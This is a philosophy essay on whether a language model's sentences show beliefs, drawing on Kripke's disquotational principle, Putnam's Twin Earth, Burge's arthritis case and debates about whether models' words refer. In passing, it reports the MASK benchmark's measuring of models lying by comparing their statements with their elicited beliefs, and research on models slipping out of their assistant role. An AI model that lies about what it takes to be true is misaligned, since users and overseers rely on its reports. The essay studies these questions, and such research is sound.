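# Attributing beliefs to language models from their words

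## The step from a sentence to a belief

People learn much of what they know about one another's beliefs from speech. When a woman says that London is pretty, and nothing suggests that she is lying or joking, her listeners conclude that she believes it. Philosophers have asked what justifies this step, and they have found cases where it fails or where it is unclear what the speaker believes. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce fluent sentences on almost any subject. Whether the output "London is pretty" shows a belief about London depends on what the words mean when a model produces them, whether a model has beliefs at all, and how the meaning of words relates to the content of beliefs.

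### Belief and content

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. People can believe something without deliberating about it or consciously thinking of it at the time. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that ordinary adults believe they have heads. Most philosophers today class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition, and a proposition is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition; for example, one person may hope that there is life on other planets while another doubts it.

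The content of a belief is what the belief represents as being so. English speakers usually state it with a that-clause. In "Ahmed believes that the earth moves", the words "that the earth moves" give the content, and Ahmed's belief is true if the earth does move. Beliefs have components, which philosophers call concepts, that recur in other beliefs. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich gives the example of his concept of water, which is part of his belief that water is H2O, his belief about what fills Lake Michigan, and his desire for a glass of water. He also notes a conspicuous correlation between the concepts in a belief and the words a person would use to express it. Listeners rely on that correlation whenever they infer someone's thoughts from their words.

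Philosophers disagree about what determines content. Externalists hold that the content of at least some beliefs depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn: a burn is on the skin, but it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment applies the idea to language. On a distant planet, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of an Earth speaker says "Water is wet" there, the duplicate is talking about that other liquid. Later writers extended the point from words to beliefs.

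Internalists hold that at least one kind of content, the kind that explains behaviour, depends only on what is inside the thinker, and they call it narrow content. Putnam's two speakers, after all, would both reach for a glass when thirsty, apparently for the same reason. An externalist can say that a word's public meaning carries over into a speaker's belief even when the speaker knows little about the thing in question. An internalist expects the word's public meaning and the content of the speaker's belief to differ fairly often.

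### How a language model produces text

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. The function can't produce a reply by itself. Surrounding software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, repeating these steps to build a reply. Engineers call this sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same question. People also use "language model" more loosely to mean the whole chatbot.

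The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make the function in stages. During pre-training, they feed a neural network enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections whenever its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text in a fitting style. In post-training, developers refine the model for use by training it further on selected examples and rewarding outputs that human judges prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check for correctness.

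According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a base model can play many characters by predicting what each would say, and post-training teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful "Assistant". Post-training ties the model to this role only loosely. In the paper's experiments, models slipped out of the role, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a related proposal by Marks and colleagues, the Persona Selection Model, in which post-training selects and refines one of the many personas that the network learned to simulate. If a chatbot has beliefs, then, they might belong to the trained network, to one running conversation, or to the character, and the word "system" does not specify which.

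### Kripke's principles

In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke stated the everyday step from speech to belief as a principle so that he could test it. Under his disquotational principle, if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then that speaker believes that p. It is called disquotational because the quotation marks are removed. Any suitable English sentence can replace p in both places, so the principle is a schema with infinitely many instances, as Nathan Salmon remarks in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*. Kripke excludes ambiguous sentences. He also excludes sentences with words such as "you", since someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that the reader of this sentence is wonderful.

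A "normal speaker" uses every word in the standard way and combines the words according to standard grammar. For "London is pretty", she must use "London" as a name of London and "is pretty" to say that it is attractive. This condition excludes people who misunderstand a word. "On reflection" excludes slips, inattention and momentary confusion. "Sincerely" excludes lying, acting and irony.

Kripke doesn't explain "assents", except to say that a similar principle holds for sincere affirmation and assertion. But the word does exclude producing a sentence without endorsing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, use the case of Robin, a pupil who is told to read aloud the line "The side gate is closed" from her worksheet and add a comment. She says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Asserting this would be absurd, because asserting something presents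 the speaker as believing it. This absurdity is known as Moore's paradox. Robin's remark isn't absurd, because she is only reading the first part aloud.

Zheng and colleagues asked 12 language models whether such remarks make sense. The models answered "yes" more often when the remark was part of a reading exercise than when it was asserted, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting from reading when they judged Robin. Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's judgements about what a speaker must have in mind did not match what the same model would say in the speaker's position. They conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. A model's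 ability to judge Robin is therefore poor evidence that its own outputs are assertions.

Kripke also gives a stronger, biconditional form: a normal English speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p", sincerely and on reflection, if and only if that speaker believes that p. Unlike the simple form, this version lets a listener infer that a speaker lacks a belief when the speaker does not assent. It excludes reticent speakers because people keep quiet about their beliefs out of shyness, secrecy or tact. The stronger form is risky for chatbots because developers train them to decline many questions, so a refusal to endorse a sentence may reflect a policy and reveal nothing about belief.

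The translation principle extends the method to other languages. If a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it is true in the language of the translation. Suppose a French speaker sincerely assents to "Dieu existe". The French version of the disquotational principle yields "Il croit que Dieu existe", which translates as "He believes that God exists". Kripke means translation that preserves content, which excludes replacing a joke with a different joke. He adds, following W. V. Quine, that a listener who treats another person's English as her own is already translating, with each word translated as itself. Anyone who reads a chatbot's English at face value likewise assumes that its words mean what their own do. Kripke wanted to show that these principles, which seem harmless, can lead us to attribute contradictory beliefs to someone, as they do with Pierre, a Frenchman who calls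 the same city pretty in French and not pretty in English.

### The inference for a model

Applied to a language model, the step from a sentence to a belief needs more premises than Kripke had to state:

1. The system outputs "p".
2. The output is meaningful.
3. The output counts as the system's sincere assent to "p".
4. The system has beliefs.
5. The public meaning of "p" is the content of the belief that the output expresses.

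These premises imply that the system believes that p. Kripke could assume that his speakers had beliefs because they were people.

Even a report of what a model said can be false. If a chatbot writes "London is not pretty" and a user drops the "not" when copying the answer, the user will report the opposite of what the chatbot said. Sampling causes a less obvious problem. A model may output "London is pretty" in six runs out of ten and "London is not pretty" in the other four. Both sentences are real outputs, but either one alone may be no better a guide to what the model believes than a slip of the tongue is to what a person believes.

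Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the absence of meaning with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks state nothing, whereas a student named Luke who texts the same sentence says something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Ants also assent to nothing, so more than one premise fails. Only meaning fails when a child hears from a prankster that "gorms are nocturnal" and repeats it. The child has beliefs and is sincere, but the prankster made up the word "gorm", so the clause "that gorms are nocturnal" states no proposition.

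An actor who says "London is pretty" on stage is not assenting to anything, even though he has beliefs, the sentence is meaningful, and he would express a belief about London by saying it in ordinary conversation. Some researchers look for a similar gap between words and beliefs in language models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statements with the beliefs that testers elicit from it separately, and uses the mismatch to measure lying. This method presupposes that the model has beliefs, which the paper acknowledges is disputed.

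The premise about sincere assent also introduces a circularity. Stich points out that it is hard to explain what a sincere assertion is without mentioning the belief that causes it. If sincerity requires belief, then calling a model's output sincere already grants that the model believes something, which is what the inference should establish. To avoid this, Stich supposes that most straightforward assertions share a typical causal history, which marks them as sincere. This is reasonable for people, whose straightforward assertions far outnumber their lies. It is much less clear that text sampled from a trained network has the relevant kind of causal history.

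A weaker reading of the premise avoids the circularity. It requires only that the output is not a lie, performance, joke or quotation, and that it serves in the conversation as the system's own answer. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn set conditions on assertion that also do not mention belief: the outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. They think a model that has only been pre-trained fails the first condition.

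On the thin reading, a system can meet the standard for assent without having any beliefs. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an example from this debate, an airport loudspeaker announcement that either an employee or a computer might make. Suppose the computer announces that gate 12 has closed. The sentence is meaningful, nobody is joking, and passengers rightly rely on it. If the computer had a belief about the gate, these words would be the obvious way to state its content, but few people would say it has one.

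Finally, a sincere speaker's words may have a public meaning that differs from the belief she is expressing. A theatre critic who thinks that "bemused" means "amused" writes that the audience was bemused, but she believes that it was amused. Kripke's condition of normal speech excludes her, and the case is easy because it is clear what she had in mind. Philosophers disagree about harder cases, such as that of a patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh although arthritis affects only joints.

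### Three separate questions

Most disputes about language models concern three of these matters: whether a model's words mean anything, whether the model has beliefs, and whether the meaning of its words gives the content of those beliefs. Writers often shift from one to another without saying so.

Words can be meaningful even when whatever produced them believes nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, observe that a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty machine by accident. The copy inherits its meaning from whoever wrote the original. For the same reason, Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. Beliefs can also exist without words to express them. A dog that waits at the door at six o'clock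 plausibly believes that someone is coming home.

In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors argue that correct answers are not enough to show that a language model has beliefs. They reject as too simple the argument that many models correctly name the capital of France, so they know what it is, and therefore have a belief about it, since knowledge is a kind of belief. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, they argue, not every representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, and someone has to show that the same is true of the model's states.

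Regular behaviour also does not settle by itself whether a model has beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence of belief if having beliefs just is behaving in a way that beliefs predict well. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether that view is right, and a sceptic who thinks belief requires something more can accept all their results without concluding that the models have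 beliefs.

Even if a model has beliefs, we still have to work out what they are from its words. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences, which are degrees of confidence in propositions. But they warn that scientists' reports of those credences may be generally false, because the experimental methods may not track them. Smolin and Wilder's tests of some weaker models show how this could happen. The models' answers to differently worded questions sometimes seemed to depend on one underlying state, but the numerical scale shifted with the wording. When such a model outputs "60 per cent", it may have a stable degree of confidence other than 60 per cent.

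## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

A word refers when it stands for something, as "Peano" stands for the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and "water" for a certain liquid. If the words in a model's output stand for nothing, then a model's "London is pretty" is not a claim about London and can't express a belief about it. Suppose a chatbot writes a biography of Peano and gets parts of it wrong. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that nobody could call those parts false unless the text refers to Peano or is at least about him.

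### The argument from strings

A model trained only on text has received nothing but strings of symbols. It has never seen or tasted an apple, and it can't sort apples from oranges. The arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for, so it seems that no amount of training on arrangements could connect "apple" with apples. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated a related worry with a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. In Koch's retelling in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus might learn to imitate perfectly how people use "coconut", but it still wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. But Bender and Koller were asking whether a system can learn meanings, and a system's words might have meanings it hasn't learned.

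Many chatbots now process images as well as text. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, argues that this does not guarantee that their words refer to anything, because a model that receives pixels may still represent only patterns among pixels.

The argument from strings is convincing if what a word refers to depends on what its user knows. Philosophers long favoured a theory of this kind, which Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. In this theory, a speaker associates a name with a description, such as "the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great", and the name refers to whoever fits that description.

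### How people refer to things they know little about

Kripke argued that people often refer to things without having a description that fits them. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt his argument using Luke, a logic student who texts that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose Luke has read one sentence about Peano, and it was false. The only substantial description he has fits Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's description, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so his word must refer to Peano, about whom he knows almost nothing.

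In Kripke's own account, someone first fixes what a name refers to, as when parents name a baby or a speaker stipulates that a name will apply to whatever fits a certain description. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. Kripke imagines a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The man can't remember who mentioned Feynman and would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. He still refers to Feynman when he says "Feynman", because a chain of speakers connects his use of the name to Feynman. Kripke adds that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, a condition that is difficult for machines to meet. He thought that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", work in much the same way, except that people first fix their reference with samples.

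In Putnam's thought experiment, a different liquid, which he calls XYZ, fills the rivers of a distant planet called Twin Earth, and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. A speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth both believe that "water" names the clear liquid that falls as rain and quenches thirst. Their beliefs don't distinguish the two liquids, but an English speaker can truly say that Twin Earth has no water, only XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that chemists discovered what water was when they worked out its composition, and did not redefine the word. What the word refers to must then depend on something outside the speakers' heads, namely the liquid each community had been using the word for.

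Putnam also considered people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, which he could not do unless his word "beech" referred to beeches. It refers to them because he relies on other people in his community who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and it lets a whole community use a word that only a few of its members could apply correctly.

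### The reply from the history of words

Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument from strings. They grant that a language model lacks the experiences and abilities of ordinary speakers, and perhaps their beliefs too. But Luke has no experience of Peano either, and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so a lack of this sort doesn't prevent a word from referring. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back to him through other people's uses. The text in a model's training data has such a history too, because people wrote "Peano" to talk about Peano. The model's lack of access to that history doesn't matter, since Luke is mistaken about the history of his own word and still refers to Peano.

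Now suppose developers train a model on the same sentence that Luke read, and it outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Whether its "Peano" refers depends on whether this use continues the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen think that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They count chatbots' fairly ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does, but say they have no decisive argument. They firmly conclude only that the argument from strings fails.

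Mandelkern and Linzen also examine reasons for thinking that a model could not belong to a linguistic community. Perhaps a speaker who uses "elm" must be able to infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". A model could meet this requirement, because relations between words are what it learns best. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes this inferential meaning from referential meaning and concludes that language models have both. Ambiguity looks harder. When a person says "Kim won't eat the kiwi", we settle whether she means the fruit or the bird by asking what she had in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's text can settle this without any intention. The neighbouring sentences usually show which is meant, and so do the probabilities of the words the model might have produced instead, since the names of other birds will be more likely if "kiwi"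 refers to the bird.

Their last case is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and remarks about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a person, and readers assume he really wants to get out. The case therefore can't show that the words would still refer if no mind produced them.

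Training might also be the wrong sort of contact with a word's history. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the fact that Kant was expressing a thought is irrelevant to the count. The essay nevertheless holds that a chatbot's statements can be true or false, because the chatbot's designers built it to give true answers. It compares these statements to automated messages. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's computer sends an offer addressed to "Samuel". The name refers to one of them, although no employee had either man in mind. This account still depends on human speakers, since the essay accepts that a duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident, without training on human writing, would state no truths.

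### What a word's history leaves unexplained

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that history alone does not explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another. He calls the view that it does "naïve externalism". He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse it, but he thinks their optimism rests on it.

His argument starts from the idea that explanations compare cases. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. Syphilis didn't guarantee the disease, but it distinguished John from the others. Similarly, we can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ by saying that H2O figures in the history of the English word and XYZ does not. But this history doesn't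 explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone has ever named also contained oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since chemists apply the word to pure H2O and never to pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, which is not pure, so the rest of us would have to defer only to their scientific usage. That usage also varies, since a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment means something stricter. Explaining how ordinary speakers defer to the right uses seems to require the beliefs and abilities that naïve externalism tried to do without.

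This is a good objection to the claim that causal history alone determines reference, but it applies to human words as much as to a model's. Something else, perhaps the interests of early speakers, must have made "water" refer to the liquid and not to one of its elements. A model doesn't have to repeat that step if it can inherit the result. The word "water" in a printed book does not refer to oxygen, even though the printing press did nothing to rule oxygen out. Ostertag's other point is therefore more serious for language models. On Kripke's account, passing a name on also requires an intention, which a model may not have. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

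### Doubts about reference itself

Baggio and Murphy object on internalist grounds. They accept Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for names and words for natural kinds, but warn against extending it to words in general. In their view, the history of a word like "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts, which organise knowledge, bodily states and actions, rather than to an object that someone once pointed to. Words such as "here" and "us" need a speaker with a location and companions, and it is unclear what location a language model has.

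Koch thinks the class is wider than this. People can introduce a word by pointing to typical examples and extending it to everything of the same type, and he argues that "money", "woman" and "point guard" work this way as well as "gold". If so, a model could inherit their reference too. Even his view covers only part of the sentence "London is pretty". "London" is an ordinary name, but people disagree about what is pretty, and there may be no objective type for "pretty" to pick out.

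Baggio and Murphy also deny that words refer at all. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people refer, by using words together with their intentions and their mental models of the world. In their example, John and James are hunting each other. We might accurately say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Since no single event could be both skilful and unskilful, they conclude that such descriptions reflect how human minds organise the scene, and that words like "skilful" don't correspond in any simple way to things in the world. An externalist could answer that there were two chases, so one could be skilful and the other unskilful.

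They support this with the example of a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, even if it were as fluent as that of a model trained on Wikipedia. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that fluency is enough for meaning, but not for Mandelkern and Linzen, who would also deny that the output refers, since nobody ever used the trails to talk about anything.

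Baggio and Murphy propose aboutness in place of reference. On their view, a chatbot that summarises research on electrons does not refer to anything, but its text is still about electrons, as it would be if a person had written it, and readers can check whether it is true. Whether the chatbot refers therefore makes little difference to someone checking the summary. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*.

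### Using a language that others maintain

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that philosophers asking whether a language model's words are meaningful have often applied theories of how mental states get their content, when they should have applied theories of how words get theirs. He doubts that a model with only pre-training satisfies the theories of mental content. But its words could still be meaningful, because words, unlike thoughts, can rely on a language that already exists.

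Grindrod first adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. On this account, a community associates a body of information with each name, and some of that information may be false. "Producers" deal with the name's bearer directly, can recognise it and add to the information, while "consumers" only draw on what the producers supply. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we all use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have evidently absorbed the relevant information, since they can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase the answers. Even early models such as GPT-2 had some success at identifying whether a name in a sentence referred to a person, a place or an organisation.

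Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this condition, so the account he applies to models is weaker than the original. Grindrod's claim that models are only consumers also best fits text-trained systems. A system that takes input from cameras or laboratory instruments and reports new facts from it might partly fill the role of a producer.

Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains meaning by what words are for. A bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. A statement likewise serves to produce a belief in the hearer by corresponding to a state of affairs. People keep making statements because both speakers and hearers benefit. On Millikan's view, a particular use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it was used. The function plays no part in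 explaining an ant trail that happens to look like a word. Grindrod argues that it does help to explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word where they did. He thinks that a simple program that predicts each word from the one before it isn't sensitive enough to those factors. However, the simple program and the language model both learn from the same record of human usage, so the difference looks like one of degree, and he doesn't say how much sensitivity is enough.

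On both theories, words can be meaningful without an intention behind each use. Grindrod admits that expressions such as "that" remain difficult, because what they refer to often depends on gestures, tone of voice or what the people talking can see, and a model has little access to these.

### Libraries and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses. On this view, which they call bibliotechnism, models pass on what people have written and have no thoughts of their own. It implies that a model's words refer only derivatively, as the words on a photocopy do. A biographer who writes "Shakespeare" refers to him in what Lederman and Mahowald call the basic way, which by definition requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

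Unlike photocopiers, language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to show how these sentences could still get their meaning from human writing. One program copies single words at random from a collection of human texts. Each word may refer, because it comes from a human original. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the whole string means nothing, because the words are in that order by accident. Another program replaces the name in a human sentence, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

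Preserving grammar is not generally enough to give new sentences meaning, since a sentence can be grammatical nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald propose that language models preserve intelligibility, meaning that they produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would almost certainly produce gibberish after training on gibberish. On this view, a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, even if the model has no beliefs.

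Newly coined names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier reference to inherit. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but did not establish how reliably they do.

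A defender of bibliotechnism could look elsewhere for a human source of reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates. The people who give feedback in post-training might supply the reference, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that a model without such training could perform the task nearly as well. The model's creators might supply it through their general purposes. But then, if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, only the chatbot's words would refer, which seems odd. The user who wrote the prompt might supply it, but a random generator could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate, but they note that a reader would find the same words just as intelligible if the wind had written them in sand, where they would mean nothing.

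They think it is simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That intention would also predict how the model answers further questions about her. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them, along with rationality, explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count newly coined names as some evidence that models have these attitudes.

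There is some evidence that the model's "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, but it is modest. Kripke allows a speaker to fix a name's reference by description, and the words around "Marion Starlight" describe Robespierre in terms whose reference the model could have inherited. Koch, who assumes that models have no mental states, finds it plausible that they could introduce names in this way. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that a description fixes a name's reference only if someone stipulates that it does, and that stipulating requires intention. The claim that the model meant Robespierre all along would also explain very little if its later answers about Marion Starlight stopped fitting him.

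### Reference without belief

If a model's names and words for kinds of things do refer, its output can make true or false claims about the world. This would not show that the model believes those claims, just as a true dictionary entry for "elm" does not show that the dictionary has beliefs about trees. The people who wrote the entry presumably believed it, whereas a chatbot may produce a sentence that no person has ever thought of or believed.

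A name's reference also doesn't determine how people think of the thing it refers to. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, then "Marion Starlight was executed" and "Robespierre was executed" are about the same man. But a user who hasn't guessed who Marion Starlight is may be certain that Robespierre was executed and still wonder whether Marion Starlight was. Similarly, Luke and his lecturer both use "Peano" to refer to Peano, but Luke thinks of Peano as the man who proved incompleteness. If an exam asks who proved it, Luke will write "Peano", which nobody could have predicted from the name's reference alone.

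## Misused words and incomplete understanding

Luke is wrong about Peano, but he knows that "Peano" is a mathematician's name and uses it that way, whereas other people are wrong about what a word means. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that such people often have exactly the beliefs that their words express in public usage, even when they only half understand those words. If he is right, a community's use of a word helps determine what its members believe, as well as what the word refers to.

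### The arthritis case

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who has many beliefs that we would report with the word "arthritis". The patient correctly believes that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor this, the doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which is how dictionaries define it. The patient is surprised, gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

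Burge then imagines the same patient in a different community. The patient has lived the same life from birth, with the same illnesses and pains, and has heard and spoken the same words at the same times. He picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nothing he came across indicated whether it could apply to a thigh. But in this community, doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh. He is therefore using the word correctly when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh".

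In the third step, Burge concludes that this counterpart does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and that he probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His community does not use "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion. Philosophers often use the invented word "tharthritis" for the wider class of ailments. The counterpart believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and his belief is true.

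We can set out the argument like this:

1. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, although he incompletely understands "arthritis".
2. He could have had the same physical history, experiences and dispositions in a community where "arthritis" meant tharthritis.
3. In that community he would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh.
4. So what a person believes depends partly on his social surroundings, and not only on his physical history, experiences and dispositions.

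Events after the patient speaks make no difference, since Burge says we could suppose that he died as soon as he told the doctor his fear.

Burge's argument needs only two ways of using a word, whereas Putnam's argument about "water" needed two chemically different liquids. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mohan Matthen explains that samples can fix what "water" refers to because water forms a natural kind. But nobody could define a word for only the water found in North America by pointing at a sample, because the word would apply to water everywhere. Samples can't fix what "arthritis" refers to either, because it covers an assortment of diseases grouped only by a definition. If the patient's belief is still about arthritis, the community's definition must have helped to make it so. Burge thought his argument would work with almost any kind of word, including colour adjectives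 and action verbs.

The first premise goes further than Kripke's disquotational principle, which doesn't cover speakers who misuse a word. Burge thinks we should take the patient at his word anyway, though he does not claim to prove this. Sawyer (2003) notes in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that Burge accepts that other readings of the case are consistent, but thinks they require us to reinterpret much of what people say.

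### Attempts to redescribe the mistake

The simplest alternative is that the patient is wrong only about a word. He surely does have the false belief that "arthritis" applies to the ailment in his thigh. But this belief about a word doesn't explain why he was worried about his leg and went to the doctor. Anyone who denies that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh still has to say what he does believe about it. This is easier for the theatre critic who confuses "bemused" with "amused", because "amused" expresses what she had in mind, while the patient has no other word for what he believes he has.

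Several philosophers reply that the patient has a concept of his own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Kent Bach argued that the patient's odd inferences about the disease are evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis. Tim Crane added that the patient and his counterpart have the same dispositions to behave and therefore the same beliefs. On this view, both men correctly believe that they have something like tharthritis.

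Donald Davidson applied the case to himself. In an essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001), he says he used to think arthritis was joint inflammation caused by calcium deposits, and didn't know that gout counted as arthritis. Suppose he and his friend Arthur, who knows better, both tell Smith that Carl has arthritis. Burge would say they express the same belief. Davidson thinks we report both beliefs in the same words out of laziness, when little depends on the difference. If Smith were telephoning a distant doctor who needed to make a diagnosis, he would add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes the need for this addition to show that the simple report was not quite right. Burge could answer that the report was true but misleading. Davidson thinks this answer overlooks how much the content of one belief depends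 on the content of others.

Burge also points out that when someone misuses a word, people hold the speaker, and speakers hold themselves, to their community's standards. Davidson accepts this but denies that it shows what the speaker had in mind. He says we may treat people as committed to claims they did not know they were making, and may encourage standard usage because it helps communication. He is right. Someone who signs a lease without understanding "joint liability" accepts the liability, but she need not believe that she has.

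The patient's reaction to the doctor is better evidence for Burge. If he had believed all along that he had tharthritis in his thigh, the doctor's remark would have given him no reason to change his mind. He could have replied that he used the word more broadly and was right about his thigh, but instead he drops the claim. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) finds Burge's own answer to the objection unconvincing and offers a better one along these lines. The patient thinks that his grasp of "arthritis" is only partial, so no alternative concept matches his understanding. A critic can still say that the patient learned the standard concept from the doctor and only then gave up his old way of speaking. But the patient thinks that he has learned something about his thigh, not just changed how he uses a word.

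Davidson also resisted Burge's view because people normally know what they believe without needing evidence. He argued that if public meaning determines their beliefs, anyone who is wrong about a word's meaning is also wrong about the beliefs she uses it to express. Such mistakes would be common, since Burge had said that incomplete understanding is common or even normal for many words. Burge later answered that a thought about one's own belief takes its content from that belief. When the patient says "I believe I have arthritis in my thigh", "arthritis" has the same content in his report as in his belief, so the report is correct even though he could not define the word. Davidson himself says that speakers on Earth and Twin Earth each correctly report what they believe by using the word "water", but he doesn't explain why the patient could not do the same with "arthritis".

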